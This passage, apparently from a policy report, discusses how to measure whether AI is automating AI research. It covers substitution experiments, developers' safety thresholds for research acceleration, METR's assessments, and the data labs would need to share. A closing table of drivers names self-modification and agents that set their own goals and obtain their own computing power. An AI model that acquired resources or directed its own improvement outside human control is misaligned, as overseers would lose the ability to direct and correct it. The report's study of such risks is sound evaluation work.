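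The role of chips needs a separate experiment. Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that the debate over a software explosion needed experiments rather than more historical estimates. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of research labour and computing power, to see how far one can replace the other. The amounts would have to vary widely. In the formula that weights the two equally, doubling labour on fixed chips raises research output 1.33-fold if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and 1.47-fold if it is 2.58, a difference an experiment could easily miss. With ten times the labour, the gains are 1.8-fold and 4.6-fold.

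Hiring ten times as many people for an experiment would be very expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues propose using AI labour instead. The cheapest version is a survey that asks managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. But managers have little experience of such changes and an incentive to ask for more of everything.

### What developers count as a warning

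AI companies' safety policies call for stronger precautions when a model reaches certain levels of ability in AI research. Anthropic's policy refers to "dramatic acceleration". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 each have two levels.

| Developer and level | Warning sign | Does AI have to work alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI research accelerates dramatically | No |
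| OpenAI, High | AI helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | No |
| OpenAI, Critical | An AI research scientist surpasses people, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of its 2024 time for several months | Only for the first sign |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has substantially sped up AI progress | No |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | Yes |

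OpenAI describes its Critical level as fully automated AI research, but people working with AI could also produce the fivefold speed-up. None of these definitions requires a system to have its own aims or resources. A company could therefore meet several of them while people still made every important decision.

METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical level and would not enable fully automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A threshold based on pace can catch an acceleration that autonomy tests would miss, but it may do so only after the acceleration has begun.

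### Data that only laboratories hold

Most of these tests need information that companies don't publish. Cunningham and colleagues ask for:

- the share of research spending that goes on staff, experiments, data and running AI, and how each has grown
- the computing power used to train models since 2024, with efficiency gains measured at several scales
- staff numbers by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers
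- the share of technical advances that AI produced
- total research spending each year, with an index of the prices paid

In a separate March 2026 paper on measuring the automation of AI research, Alan Chan and colleagues also propose tracking how researchers divide their time. If researchers spend fewer hours directing agents, the agents could be growing more autonomous, though staff could also have become careless.

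Companies have reasons for secrecy. In the response that ETV Bharat published, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that revealing what drives the company's speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. A company would reveal much less by publishing its staff totals and shares of spending than by publishing its research methods, and an outside evaluator could check the figures first.

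| Proposed driver | What to vary or measure | Result in favour | Result against | Main way to be misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General intelligence | Broad and specialist models with equal training budgets | The broad model improves AI more | The specialist does as well | Larger training runs improve everything at once |
| Self-modification | Freedom to rewrite the improver | The lead widens over generations | Separate programs improve as fast | Lucky scores and tests with a maximum |
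| Task coverage | Success on a random sample of real research tasks | Each increase brings the next one sooner | Coverage rises but output doesn't | Tidy benchmarks stand in for real work |
| Research efficiency | Cost of a fixed result on fixed chips | Cost halves faster than total research doubles | Cost falls slowly or only with new chips | Training costs stand in for running costs |
| Research judgement | Who chooses the experiments | Better choosers make much more progress | Many cheap experiments do as well | Experts rate plans before results exist |
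| Task autonomy | Amount of human direction for the same model | Output grows faster with less direction | Output grows equally under all arrangements | The adviser supplies the missing skill |
| Full-process autonomy | Human interventions in each generation | Unaided generations improve faster | People can stay involved without slowing growth | Small models behave differently from large ones |
| Goal and resource autonomy | Who sets targets and obtains computing | Self-directed agents improve AI faster | Owner-directed agents do as well | Ability to spread looks like ability to improve |
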